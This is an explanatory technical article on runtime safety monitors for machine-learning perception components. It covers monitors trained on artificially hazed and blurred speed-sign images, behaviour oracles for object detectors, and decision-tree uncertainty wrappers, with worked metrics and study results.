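# Runtime safety monitors trained on degraded data to detect unsafe performance of a machine-learning component

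## What a runtime monitor does and why it cannot simply check the answers

A runtime safety monitor runs alongside a machine-learning model in operation and warns when the rest of the system should not rely on the model's outputs. Engineers want such monitors in cars, aircraft and medical devices because testing before release cannot cover every situation the model will meet. One way to build a monitor is to deliberately degrade test data, measure how badly the model performs on it, and train a second model to recognise the conditions in which the first performs badly.

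*Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues, 2024) uses a neural network that sorts small images of speed-limit signs into seven limits, from 30 to 120 km/h, and gets 98% of ordinary test images right. If a car using such a classifier drives into fog, the signs turn grey and lose their edges, but the classifier still names a limit because none of its seven possible answers means "unreadable". Its confidence scores are little help, because a network's accuracy can fall on altered inputs while its confidence stays high. In the laboratory, researchers can detect errors by comparing each answer with the image's true label, but the images a car captures on the road have no labels.

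A traditional safety monitor checks measured quantities against rules that experts wrote in advance. This works well where sensors can measure the state of the system and engineers can name the hazards (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, 2026). Checking an image classifier's answers with a second device is harder, because usually nothing other than a neural network interprets images comparably well. If engineers had a checker that was always right, they would use it instead of the classifier. They turned to machine learning because nobody could write down a full specification of the task, as Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues point out in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022).

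Because a monitor can't check the correct answers at runtime, it has to infer poor performance from other signals. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 136 studies from many industries. It reports that engineers usually watch for shifts in the incoming data or in the mix of predictions, and treat those shifts as a proxy for lost accuracy. How good the proxy is depends on what the monitor observes and what its designers trained it to detect.

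### Where the monitor sits

The monitored model, here the sign classifier, is called the component. Vardal and colleagues run their monitor in parallel with it, so each camera image goes to both. The component outputs a speed limit, and the monitor estimates how far the vehicle can trust the component on images like this one. A decision unit then uses both results to choose what the vehicle does.

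The estimate is an operating state, a band of expected component performance tied to a system response. In the speed-sign example, the vehicle drives normally when expected accuracy is above 70%. Between 40% and 70%, it limits its top speed to give itself time to collect more images before acting on a sign. Below 40%, it hands over to a human or stops. Vardal and colleagues assumed these figures for the demonstration, and 70% would be a very low threshold for normal driving in a real product. A manufacturer would have to derive its own thresholds by analysing how misread signs affect the safety of the whole vehicle.

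The component moves from one operating state to another because the condition of its input changes. A condition is a combination of degradation types and strengths, such as mild haze with strong blur. The combination matters because a classifier may cope with haze alone and with blur alone but still fail on both together. The cause of the degradation matters less. Rain, spray and grease on the lens can all blur an image, and Vardal and colleagues argue that the monitor doesn't need to tell them apart as long as it picks up their combined effect.

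Because of the parallel layout, this monitor never receives the component's answer. If the component reads one sign correctly in the fog and misreads the next, the monitor cannot directly distinguish the two cases. Its only information specific to this component comes from the labels in its training data.

The thresholds belong to a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Part of the evidence for the sign reader is its 98% accuracy, which its developers measured on undegraded images. That figure is weak evidence of the component's reliability in dense fog, so the argument that relies on it has a gap. Besides its immediate use while driving, a warning from the monitor can therefore prompt engineers to check whether the safety case still holds.

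Drivers already depend on monitors like this. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that perceives the road through cameras alone, includes what Tesla calls a degradation detection system, which is meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, investigated nine crashes in poor visibility, one of them fatal. According to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in the crashes it reviewed the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. The finding is preliminary, and the investigation continues. NHTSA's summary doesn't describe how Tesla built the detector, so the case isn't evidence for or against training on degraded data, but it does show that a correct warning can come too late to be useful. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01*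 (2026), NHTSA asks Tesla three questions that are worth asking about any monitor: how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view, how long after that the driver gets an alert, and which conditions the system cannot recognise at all.

### What a monitor can observe

Designers have four sources of information to choose from, and many monitors combine several.

- The input. For a camera image this could be its brightness or contrast, or features that a second neural network extracts from the pixels.
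- Other sensors. An aircraft's position and attitude, for instance, show whether it is on a normal approach to the runway, which the image alone may not settle.
- The component's internal activations, meaning the numbers its intermediate layers produce on the way to an answer. A monitor can store the pattern typical of correct answers and treat a departure from it as a sign of failure.
- The component's outputs. These include its confidence scores, and also the consistency of successive answers: a sign that reads 50, then 80, then 50 in consecutive frames points to at least one mistake.

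What a monitor reads determines when it can act. A monitor that needs only the input or other sensors can reject an image before the component has processed it, and Dario and colleagues place such monitors first in a chain. A monitor that reads the component's activations or outputs has to wait for the component to run.

Guidance from the European aviation regulator, EASA, divides the targets of monitoring a little differently, into the input, the output and the "situation representation", the component's internal picture of the scene. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes a monitor for the situation representation as missing. This is true only if such a monitor must check what the internal activations represent. Dario and colleagues list many methods that monitor activations, but those methods look for statistically unusual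 values and do not check whether the values represent a runway.

### Outside the specification, unfamiliar, or wrong

"Is something amiss?" can mean three different things, and researchers from different fields have often answered one while appearing to answer another.

A safety engineer asks whether the system is outside its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which its designers specified it to work. These may include weather, time of day, geography and speed. The idea comes from the car industry. If the specification for the sign reader excludes visibility below 100 metres, a car driving in 80-metre visibility is outside its ODD, however well the classifier performs.

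Machine-learning researchers have more often asked whether the input is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike the component's training data. An image can be unfamiliar in appearance, as when fog washes out a sign of a known type, or in content, as when a classifier trained only on the seven speed limits from 30 to 120 km/h receives an image of a 20 km/h sign.

Neither question is about whether the component's answer is right. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argued that a safety monitor exists to determine this, and proposed judging monitors by whether they discard incorrect predictions. They call an input out-of-model-scope when the component gets it wrong. The scope is specific to one component, so retraining the classifier changes it even if the road and the specification stay the same. The scope is also theoretical, because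 drawing its boundary would require the true label of every possible input, and nobody has those labels at runtime.

The following cases, invented for the sign reader, show how the answers come apart.

| Case | Inside the ODD? | Like the training data? | Component right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day, ordinary 60 sign, read as 80 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Light haze that the specification allows but the training images lacked, sign read correctly | Yes | No | Yes |
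| Night driving, which the specification excludes although the training images included it, sign read correctly | No | Yes | Yes |

Even an OOD detector that works perfectly will let the misread 60 sign through, because nothing about the image is unfamiliar. In the light haze, the same detector makes the opposite mistake and rejects a good answer. Errors on familiar inputs are common. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set monitor thresholds, notes that even the training set usually contains examples that the trained classifier gets wrong.

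Training data often strays outside the specification, as in the night-driving case. Dario and colleagues checked a public set of 12,212 synthetic runway images against the landing conditions they had specified, and only about 64% complied. They removed the rest before training, and in their scheme the training distribution lies wholly inside the ODD. This is a sensible design choice, but nothing guarantees that a system's training distribution will match its ODD.

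The terminology is not settled either. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* also uses the phrase "out of model scope", but for an input that fails to activate the meaningful internal features on which the component relies. By that definition, a monitor should discard a prediction that isn't based on those features, even if it is correct. Dario and colleagues define the scope by correctness, but use "out-of-model-scope monitor" for any monitor that uses the component's activations or outputs. A monitor trained on degraded data fits badly into their scheme because it uses only the input, as their OOD monitors do, but its training labels depend on how well one particular component performs.

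### Counting what a monitor gains and costs

A monitor that rejects every prediction misses no errors but is useless, so Guerin and colleagues compare monitors on three quantities. In the general version, they score the system's safety and its task performance from each prediction to the end of the run. Safety gain is the average improvement in the safety score due to the monitor. Residual hazard is the remaining gap in safety score between the monitored system and one with a perfect component. Availability cost is the loss in the task score.

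Nobody can compute those scores for every situation a car might meet, so practical studies fall back on counting. Dario and colleagues give the simplest form, for a monitor that accepts or rejects each of $n$ images independently:

- safety gain $= TP/n$, where $TP$ is the number of wrong outputs that the monitor rejects;
- residual hazard $= FN/n$, where $FN$ is the number of wrong outputs that it accepts;
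- availability cost $= FP/n$, where $FP$ is the number of correct outputs that it rejects.

Suppose the sign reader processes 100 images in fog and gets 20 of them wrong. The monitor rejects 22 images, of which 14 were errors and 8 were correct. Safety gain is 0.14, residual hazard 0.06 and availability cost 0.08. The first two always add up to the component's error rate, here 0.20, because the monitor either catches or misses each error. In the more familiar measures for classifiers, the monitor has a recall of 70% (it caught 14 of 20 errors) and a false-alarm rate of 10% (it rejected 8 of 80 correct answers).

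Safety gain and availability cost depend heavily on how often the component fails. Suppose the fog lifts and the component makes only 2 errors in 100 readings, while the monitor still catches 70% of errors and rejects 10% of correct readings. Safety gain drops to 0.014 and availability cost rises to 0.098, so the car throws away seven correct readings for every error it catches. Vardal and colleagues worry that people may then start to ignore the warnings or switch the monitor off.

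Simple counting also treats every error as equally bad, although mistaking a 30 sign for a 20 is far less dangerous than mistaking a stop sign for a 30. It penalizes the monitor for rejecting a correct answer even when the car's specification excluded operation in those conditions, as in the night-driving case. And because it scores each image separately, it can make a monitor look much better than it is. Guerin and colleagues ran 53 simulations in which a pedestrian steps out in front of a car while smoke, sun flare or some other fault spoils the camera image. Image by image, their monitor had a safety gain of 0.187 and an availability cost of only 0.065. When they scored the same monitor by collisions and time spent driving, it prevented half of the accidents but cut availability by 80%, because a single false alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run.

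The three measures also fit poorly with monitors that report operating states. The formulas require a yes or a no, but in the "restricted" state the car slows down and keeps using the component's answers. Anyone who applies the measures to such a monitor first has to decide whether a slowdown counts as a rejection.

Researchers disagree about what a monitor should learn, given that it cannot check the component's answers. Vardal and colleagues train theirs to recognise operating states from degraded datasets. They alter the inputs in each dataset to match one condition, then label the dataset by the component's accuracy on the whole set. Others train a monitor on the component's individual right and wrong answers to estimate the chance that the current output is wrong. Still others propose a monitor that flags any input that is unlike the training data or breaks a rule engineers set in advance,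 without learning from failures.

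## Learning the operating state from degraded datasets

Engineers can measure in advance how often the classifier misreads signs in fog of a given thickness, although they cannot check an individual reading on the road. Vardal and colleagues use such measurements to train a second neural network, called a state monitor, which estimates the classifier's operating state from the image alone.

The best argument for a state monitor is that its labels come from tests of the component it monitors, since haze that ruins one classifier may barely affect another. Suppose two carmakers train different classifiers on the same sign images, and one classifier stays accurate in haze twice as thick as the other can handle. An OOD detector that only compares inputs with the training images would warn both cars at the same thickness of haze, whereas a state monitor trained for each classifier would warn them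 at different thicknesses.

Those tests also show how conditions in combination affect the classifier. An engineer writing the warning rule by hand would have to guess how much blur the classifier tolerates at each level of haze, and do the same for noise, glare and colour shifts. With degraded datasets, the engineer can measure the effect of each combination and train the second network on the results.

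To use the method, engineers have to run the component but don't have to see inside it, so the method should also work on a component that a supplier delivers as a sealed product. They can reuse labelled test images they already have.

### Degrading the images

Vardal and colleagues divide the work into seven steps. In step 1, engineers list the factors likely to reduce the component's accuracy and write a transformation that imitates each one. The factors can come from the environment or from the system itself, for instance its sensors. For the sign reader, the team began with fog and heavy rain and modelled two effects on the image, haze and blur. Each transformation takes a clean image and a strength $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, and returns a degraded image.

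The haze transformation lays an even colour over the picture. Let $x_{i,j}$ be the pixel at position $(i,j)$, with its red, green and blue values, and let $C$ be the colour of the haze. The new pixel is

$$x'_{i,j} = (1-\epsilon)\,x_{i,j} + \epsilon\,C$$

At $\epsilon = 0$ the image is unchanged, and at $\epsilon = 1$ the haze colour fills it. In between, the sign loses contrast, because the haze multiplies the difference in brightness between digit and background by $1-\epsilon$, whatever the haze colour. For example, a sign might have a black digit with a brightness of 20 on a white background of 240, on the usual scale from 0 to 255. With a grey haze of 200 and $\epsilon = 0.4$, the digit rises to 92 and the background falls to 224, so the difference shrinks from 220 to 132. At $\epsilon = 0.8$ it is only 44.

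The blur transformation replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it:

$$x'_{i,j} = \sum_{k=-d}^{d}\;\sum_{l=-d}^{d} \alpha_{k,l}\;x_{i+k,\,j+l}$$

The weights $\alpha_{k,l}$ add up to 1 and follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve, so the central pixel counts most and distant ones least. The strength $\epsilon$ sets the width of the curve, and a wider curve mixes in pixels from further away. The images in this experiment are only 32 by 32 pixels and the strokes of the digits are a few pixels across, so even moderate blur can make a 30 look like an 80.

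Vardal and colleagues applied both effects evenly across the image for simplicity. Their method also allows uneven degradation, such as blur in the centre and haze at the edges, with the affected area as another factor to vary. Where no simple formula is adequate, engineers could use a generative network to add realistic weather to an image.

Step 2 is to build the degraded datasets. The starting images should represent the operating environment without degradation. The team took 4,110 images from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a public collection of sign photographs, with 450 to 750 images for each of the seven speed limits. These were the component's test images, on which it had scored 98%. Test images are the right choice because a network often does better on images it has learned from, so using training images would overstate its accuracy.

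The range of strengths should match what the vehicle will encounter. Where fog never fully lifts, for example, the lowest haze level should be the thinnest fog the vehicle will encounter, not zero. Vardal and colleagues first chose five levels for each factor: 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. After looking at the resulting images, they multiplied the haze levels by 0.8 and the blur levels by 0.6 to avoid unrealistic images.

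Without this correction, haze at full strength would have made every image in five of the datasets blank. The classifier would have assigned the same class to all of them, so its accuracy could not have exceeded 18%, the share of the most common sign. The monitor could then have scored well on the most dangerous state by recognising blank images.

Every level of haze goes with every level of blur. For $n$ starting images, $\rho$ levels per factor and $f$ factors, the number of degraded images is

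$$N = n \times \rho^{f}$$

Here that gives $4{,}110 \times 5^2 = 102{,}750$ images in 25 datasets, with the same haze and the same blur on every image in a dataset. A third factor at five levels would make it 513,750 images. The team applied the transformations one after the other. The order makes no difference with even haze and this kind of blur, at least away from the image's edges, because the blur's weights add up to 1 and averaging therefore leaves a uniform layer of colour unchanged. The order could matter if the effects were uneven.

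### From accuracy to operating state

In step 3, the engineers run the component on each degraded dataset and record its performance. Vardal and colleagues recorded only accuracy, but they note that other measures are possible. For a sign reader, one could be the share of signs it misreads as showing a higher limit, since those errors make the car speed up.

In step 4, the engineers compare the component's accuracy on each dataset with the thresholds, here 70% and 40%, and label every image in the dataset with the resulting operating state. The table below shows how the 25 datasets were divided among the states. The image counts are based on 4,110 images per dataset, and the last column is based on the share that the team later held back for testing the monitor.

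| Operating state | Component's accuracy on the dataset | Datasets | Images | Images for testing the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 70% or more | 15 | 61,650 | 12,330 |
| Restricted | 40% to 70% | 7 | 28,770 | 5,754 |
| Stop | below 40% | 3 | 12,330 | 2,466 |

The table also shows why it helps to degrade images on purpose. On the 4,110 clean images, a component with 98% accuracy makes only about 80 errors, too few to show how it starts to fail as visibility gets worse. The ten datasets below the 70% threshold must together contain at least 16,000 errors.

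The thresholds depend on what the car does with a reading, so testing the classifier cannot determine them. In a general illustration of the method, Vardal and colleagues place normal operation above 90% and an emergency stop below 20%, instead of using 70% and 40%.

In the restricted state, the car slows down to collect more images. At half the speed, its camera takes twice as many pictures of the sign before passing it. If each reading is right 60% of the time and errors are independent, the majority of five readings will be right about 68% of the time, and the majority of eleven about 75%. In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent, because the same haze covers the sign in each picture, and a classifier that misreads one frame may well misread the next in the same way. How much the extra pictures help therefore depends on the camera, the classifier and the road. Engineers have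 to know this before they can say at what accuracy slowing down is no longer enough.

The threshold also depends on the rest of the vehicle. A car with a reliable map of speed limits could tolerate more misread signs than a car without one, so the same classifier could reasonably have a lower threshold in the car with the map.

Suppose the component gets 72% of images right in one combination of haze and blur. With the threshold at 70%, the label is "normal", and even a monitor that recognises the condition perfectly will raise no alert while the component misreads 28 signs in every 100. If the engineers raise the threshold to 75%, the label becomes "restricted", and the car slows down for all 100 signs, including the 72 that the component reads correctly. If a slowdown counts as a rejection, safety gain rises from 0 to 0.28, residual hazard falls from 0.28 to 0, and availability cost rises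 from 0 to 0.72. These differences come entirely from the change of label, because the component and the monitor's ability to judge haze are the same in both cases.

Moving a threshold can therefore reduce missed errors but increase false alarms, or the reverse, and Vardal and colleagues warn of both problems. They did not vary the thresholds in their experiment, and they leave the effect of labelling decisions on the monitor to later work. For systems that process a stream of images, they suggest reducing false alarms by warning only after several high-risk images, though this would delay the warning.

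### Training the monitor

In step 5, Vardal and colleagues grouped the images by operating state, shuffled each group and split it 80:20, which gave 82,200 images for training the monitor and 20,550 for testing it. In step 6, they trained a convolutional neural network, a standard design for images, to sort the degraded images into the three states. They did not tune the design much because they wanted to demonstrate the process rather than build the best possible monitor. In step 7, they tested the monitor using five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and trains the network five times, each time leaving out a different part for testing. The final monitor assigned 92% of the test images to the right operating state.

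A monitor that labelled every image "normal" would have scored 60%, because 15 of the 25 datasets carry that label. The 92% score is a good result for a lightly tuned network, with one-fifth as many errors.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of safety, though. Only 3 of the 25 datasets are labelled "stop". A monitor that classified all the other images correctly but never output "stop" would score 88%, four points below the published result, yet it would fail whenever the car should stop. The share of "stop" images that a monitor misclassifies as "normal" is a much better measure of the danger.

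The 60% baseline and the 92% also depend on the choice of levels. The team gave each of the 25 conditions the same number of images, although on most roads clear air is far more common than strong haze with strong blur. If the levels had been closer together at the mild end, more datasets would have counted as "normal" and both figures could have changed. The random split also made the test easier, because every condition in the test set appeared in the training set.

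Every image with the same strengths of haze and blur has the same label, whichever sign it shows and whether or not the component reads that sign correctly. If the monitor could determine both strengths exactly, it could look up the state in a table with 25 cells and score 100%. Its 8% of errors must therefore come from misjudging how degraded an image is, probably most often where two neighbouring conditions fall on opposite sides of a threshold. Some of these errors are hard to avoid, because a photograph that was dull or slightly out of focus to begin with can look much like a sharp one with added haze or blur.

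The experiment thus supports the fairly narrow claim that a small network can recognise bands of artificial haze and blur in small pictures of signs, when the bands are based on another network's measured accuracy. Vardal and colleagues present it as an initial demonstration that the approach is feasible.

### Behaviour oracles

Researchers at Michigan State University had a similar idea three years earlier. *Know What You Know* (Langford and Cheng, 2021) proposed predicting how a learning-enabled system will behave under uncertain conditions, and *Assuring the Robustness and Resiliency of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Langford, 2022) describes the method in detail. The component in Langford's experiments is an object detector, a network that finds vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists in pictures from a car's camera. The monitor, which he calls a behaviour oracle, is a second network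 that takes the same picture and predicts how well the detector will perform.

Langford's software, Enlil, creates the training data for the oracle. The user first describes an adverse condition with a set of parameters. For rainfall these include angle, density and intensity, and for a raindrop on the lens they are position, radius and blur. The user also chooses how to measure the detector's performance, defines the categories that the oracle should predict, and supplies a procedure for simulating the condition in existing images.

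Up to this point the approach closely resembles the seven steps, differing mainly in which conditions are tested. Vardal and colleagues test every point on a grid, which is manageable with two factors. Langford's simulated lens flare has seven parameters, so a grid with five levels for each would have 78,125 conditions. Random sampling requires fewer tests, but it rarely finds uncommon kinds of conditions. For example, most randomly placed raindrops do not significantly impair the detector.

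Enlil uses an evolutionary search instead. It begins with a random population of conditions, then repeatedly combines and alters them to make new ones. For each condition, it degrades a set of images and measures the detector's performance on them. It searches separately for each category. If the target is "the detector misses pedestrians", Enlil discards every condition with a different outcome. Among the rest, it favours those least like the conditions it has already stored.

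To measure the difference, Enlil describes each condition by a list of numbers, $p$, that covers both its parameters and its effect on the detector. The novelty of a condition is its average distance from its $k$ nearest neighbours among the stored conditions:

$$\text{nov}(p) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{q \,\in\, N_k(p)} \lVert p - q \rVert_2$$

$N_k(p)$ is the set of those neighbours, and $\lVert p - q \rVert_2$ is the straight-line distance between $p$ and $q$. A high score means the search has found a new way to cause the same outcome. After many rounds, the store for "misses pedestrians" might contain both light rain at a steep angle and heavy rain that falls straight down, if both make the detector miss pedestrians.

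Langford compared this search with random sampling on images from two public driving datasets, KITTI and Waymo. He simulated fog, lens flare, rainfall and raindrops on the lens, and stored between 300 and 1,200 conditions per trial. The search always produced equal numbers of conditions for each category, whereas random sampling consistently produced unequal numbers. In one example with raindrops, random sampling would have needed more than ten times as many conditions to find a comparable number of failures.

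An equal division helps a network learn the rare categories. In the speed-sign experiment, by comparison, only 12% of the images belonged to the "stop" state. But an equal division can also cause false alarms, which designers should allow for. If a third of the training conditions make the detector fail and far fewer do so on the road, the oracle may predict failure too readily, and the car will slow down unnecessarily.

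Langford defined his categories by the detector's recall, the share of the objects in an image that it finds. A condition belongs to the first category, "expected object misdetection", if it lowers recall by more than 5% over a set of validation images. The second category, "expected pedestrian misdetection", covers conditions that stay within that limit but lower recall for pedestrians by more than 1%. All other conditions count as "expected successful detection". The separate limit for pedestrians is sensible because a single figure for all objects can hide a drop in recall for the people a car is most likely to injure.

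These categories describe a change from the detector's normal performance, whereas the thresholds for the speed signs apply to accuracy itself. On unaltered KITTI images, Langford's detector found 94% of vehicles but only 70% of pedestrians and cyclists. If light fog leaves those figures unchanged, the category is "expected successful detection", although the detector still misses 30% of pedestrians and cyclists. A limit on the change shows only whether conditions have made the detector worse, so the safety case has to establish separately that its normal performance is good enough. With thresholds on accuracy itself, the monitor's labels cover both.

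The oracle's internal design also differs from a plain image classifier. Its first part isolates the added disturbance from the picture, and its second reduces the disturbance to a small set of features. A third part uses these features to estimate the parameters of the condition, such as the intensity of the rain, and a fourth predicts the detector's category from those estimates. Langford trains the fourth part first, then freezes it while training the whole network to estimate the parameters. The oracle explicitly estimates how degraded the picture is and then infers the effect on the component, whereas the speed-sign monitor has to do both implicitly. An engineer who doubts a warning can therefore check the intermediate estimate for errors, such as heavy rain on a dry day.

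Langford reports that oracles could predict a significant share of the detector's failures. Oracles trained on Enlil's conditions were at least as accurate as those trained on random ones, and needed fewer training examples. This is useful evidence about how to choose conditions for a degraded dataset. It is weaker evidence about whether a behaviour oracle is a better monitor than an OOD detector or an error predictor, because the experiment compared two ways of generating training data for the same kind of oracle. The images were real photographs with simulated weather.

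Later in 2021, *MoDALAS*, by Langford, Chan and colleagues, connected behaviour oracles to a vehicle's decisions. The aim was to give the people responsible for a system more confidence that it uses its learned components only in contexts comparable to those its developers had validated. Engineers write the system's goals as a tree, from "navigate safely" at the top to checkable requirements at the bottom. While the vehicle runs, the software checks these requirements using values that include the oracle's prediction. If a requirement fails, the software looks up a prepared response.

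The demonstration used a rover on an imagined construction site. Its oracle distinguished three levels of impact on the detector: little impact (a loss of recall below 5%), degraded (5% to 10%) and compromised (more than 10%). In one scenario, a lorry raises a dust cloud and the oracle predicts degraded detection, so the rover slows down and keeps a greater distance from obstacles until the dust settles. In another, sunlight reflected from a windscreen blinds the cameras, the oracle predicts compromised detection, and the rover halts. These responses closely match the "restricted" and "stop" states of the speed-sign example. The scenarios show how a predicted state can control a vehicle without human intervention, but they don't measure how often the oracle is right or how many collisions it would prevent.

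Vardal and colleagues do not cite the Michigan work, although the two methods have much in common. This fits Dario and colleagues' observation that monitoring methods often come from separate research communities, each of which covers only part of the risk. It would be useful to compare the two methods directly, for instance by training a speed-sign monitor on conditions from an evolutionary search and checking whether it misses fewer "stop" images than one trained on the grid.

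In 2024, Vardal and colleagues planned to make their degradations more realistic and less uniform, study the choice of labels, and try the method on tabular medical data. They expected medical data to be harder because it is less obvious which factors to vary. Haze, for example, has no clear counterpart in a table of a patient's blood pressure, age and test results. As of October 2026, the speed-sign experiment appears to have no published follow-up or independent replication.

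## Learning to predict whether each output is wrong

A state monitor gives every sign seen in the same conditions the same label, but a car acts on one reading at a time. Suppose that in a particular combination of haze and blur, the classifier reads 60 of every 100 signs correctly. A state monitor that recognises the combination perfectly would slow the car for all 100. A perfect error predictor would reject the 40 wrong readings and let the car use the other 60. If a slowdown counts as a rejection, both monitors have a safety gain of 0.40, but the state monitor has an availability cost of 0.60 and the error predictor has none.

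An error predictor can also help in clear weather. The classifier misclassifies about 2 in 100 undegraded signs, and a state monitor accepts all of these errors because the condition as a whole is "normal". If a monitor's purpose is to discard incorrect predictions, as Guérin and colleagues argue, it should be designed to catch these errors too.

An error predictor learns from a record of which images the classifier misread. Creating these training labels takes no extra work, because Vardal and colleagues already had to check every reading against the true sign. Their own labels omit this record and use only one accuracy figure per dataset.

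Real error predictors are far from perfect, so designers use them to estimate the chance of an error. Designers either measure the conditions that make errors likely or look for signs of failure in the component's internal activations.

### Uncertainty wrappers

Michael Kläs, Lisa Jöckel and colleagues at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering in Germany measure the component's operating conditions. Their uncertainty wrapper is software that surrounds the component, treats it as a black box, and gives an upper limit on the chance that each output is wrong.

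The wrapper first measures quality factors, which are conditions that could degrade the input, such as rain, darkness or dirt on the lens. A rain sensor or a small network trained to detect rain in the image can supply one of these values. The wrapper separately checks whether the component is being used outside its intended scope. For a sign reader meant for German roads, for example, it could compare the car's GPS position with the German border.

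A decision tree then sorts the cases by asking yes-or-no questions about their quality factors, such as whether the haze is thicker than a set threshold. Each path through the questions ends in a leaf. An algorithm builds the tree from training images with output-level labels, choosing the questions that best separate the component's right answers from its wrong ones. The algorithm draws the boundaries where the error rate changes, whereas engineers fixed the 25 conditions in the speed-sign experiment in advance.

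Next, engineers run a second set of labelled images through the finished tree and count the component's errors in each leaf. They need new images because the algorithm chose the tree's questions to suit the first set.

The wrapper doesn't report the observed error rate itself, because a leaf with few images could have a low rate by luck. It reports an upper confidence bound. Suppose 1,000 independent cases fall in one leaf and the component gets all of them right. If its true error rate there were $p$, the chance of seeing no errors would be $(1-p)^{1000}$. The 99% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 1%:

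$$(1-p)^{1000} = 0.01 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.01^{1/1000} \approx 0.0046$$

The wrapper would report an uncertainty of 0.46% for every image that reaches this leaf. When there are $k$ errors in $n$ cases, engineers can use the Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard formula that *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) applies to a different problem, deciding when to trust a language model that grades answers:

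$$p_{\text{upper}} = \text{BetaInv}(1-\delta;\; k+1,\; n-k)$$

BetaInv is the inverse cumulative distribution function of the beta distribution, and $\delta$ is 0.01 for 99% confidence. Five errors in 1,000 cases raise the bound to about 1.3%. The formula also limits how finely a tree can usefully divide the data. Splitting the error-free leaf into five leaves of 200 cases would raise the bound in each to 2.3%, even though the component made no errors in any of them. A bound of one in a million would take 4.6 million error-free cases in a single leaf.

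### Testing the wrapper on traffic signs

In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) tested the wrapper on the same benchmark as the speed-sign experiment. They took 1,307 series of images, each showing one sign as a car approaches it, and used 522 for training, 392 for calibration and 392 for testing. They added nine degradations to the images: rain, darkness, haze, natural backlight, artificial backlight, dirt on the sign, dirt on the lens, a steamed-up lens and motion blur.

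For calibration and testing, they drew the degradations from 2.7 million settings that combined historical weather records with German street locations. Common weather therefore appeared often in the data, and a leaf's error rate reflected the mix of conditions a car might encounter. In the speed-sign experiment, by contrast, every combination of haze and blur had equal weight.

The sign reader misread 7.89% of the test images. A majority vote over successive readings of the same sign cut the error rate to 5.57% on average and to 3.69% by the tenth image. If the errors had been independent, a vote over ten readings would have been wrong for fewer than one sign in 1,000.

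The time-series version of the wrapper estimates the chance that the voted answer is wrong. Besides the quality factors, its tree uses four facts about the readings so far: the share that agree with the vote, the number of readings, the number of different answers, and the summed certainty of the readings that agree.

Groß and colleagues compared the versions by Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of an error and the outcome (1 for an error, 0 for a correct answer). Lower scores are better. The last column shows the score for always predicting the average error rate.

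| Wrapper | Brier score | Score for always predicting the average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, single readings | 0.0661 | 0.0726 |
| Ordinary, voted answers | 0.0498 | 0.0526 |
| Time-series, voted answers | 0.0356 | 0.0526 |

The ordinary wrapper improves on the constant prediction by only 9% for single readings and 5% for voted ones. The time-series version improves on it by 32%, and two of the four new factors, the share of agreeing readings and their summed certainty, are enough to produce the whole gain. In this study, the consistency of the component's answers was a much better guide to which readings were wrong than the weather and the state of the lens, but a monitor that relies on consistency has to wait for several images.

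The time-series wrapper reported its lowest uncertainty, 0.72%, for 65.9% of the cases, with a stated confidence of 99.9%. If at most 0.72% of those answers are wrong, a car that used only them would catch more than nine in ten errors. About 15% of the answers it rejected would be wrong, so it would also reject between five and six correct answers for each error it caught. Safety gain would be about 0.051, residual hazard below 0.005, and availability cost about 0.29.

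However, the stated confidence is too high because the calibration images were not independent. The 109,760 images come from only 392 series, each showing one approach to a sign. Each series appears in 28 versions with different degradations, with ten consecutive images per version. If only the approaches counted as independent cases, even a leaf that contained all 392 without an error would have a 99.9% bound of 1.7%, more than twice the reported figure. This calculation is pessimistic, since the different degradations add some variety. The results on the test signs are also reassuring, because the wrapper's overconfidence (the part of the score due to predicting too few errors) was zero to the precision reported.

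The main objection to the wrapper is that it gives every image in a leaf the same uncertainty estimate. If a sign has graffiti on it and no quality factor covers graffiti, the wrapper reports the same low uncertainty as for a clean sign in the same weather. Defenders can reply that the estimate is still right for the leaf as a whole if graffiti is as common on the road as in the calibration data. The time-series factors can also detect problems that no sensor measures, because graffiti may make the classifier's answer change from frame to frame, but they don't help if the classifier makes the same mistake every time.

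### Hard boundaries between leaves

A smaller complaint is that the uncertainty estimate jumps between leaves. If the tree splits on whether a pedestrian is more than 15 metres away, the estimate can change sharply between 14.9 and 15.1 metres, although the picture hardly changes. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022) compared the plain tree with five alternatives that soften the jumps in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*. One was a random forest, which averages many trees. The other four used fuzzy and soft trees, either singly or in groups. These trees send each case down several branches at once with different weights.

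They used the driving simulator CARLA to generate about two million examples of pedestrians in varied weather, and tested YOLOv3, a common object detector, as the component. Always predicting the average error rate would have given a Brier score of 0.203. The plain tree scored 0.122, a 40% improvement, which is far larger than the ordinary wrapper's improvement on traffic signs. One likely reason is that the simulator recorded the weather and each pedestrian's distance and occlusion exactly, whereas a car would have to estimate these values, with some error.

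All five alternatives gave smoother estimates than the plain tree, but only the random forest had a slightly better score, 0.119. The others scored between 0.136 and 0.163. Gerber and colleagues reported much greater overconfidence for every alternative. The forest's was 0.059, for example, compared with less than 0.000001 for the plain tree.

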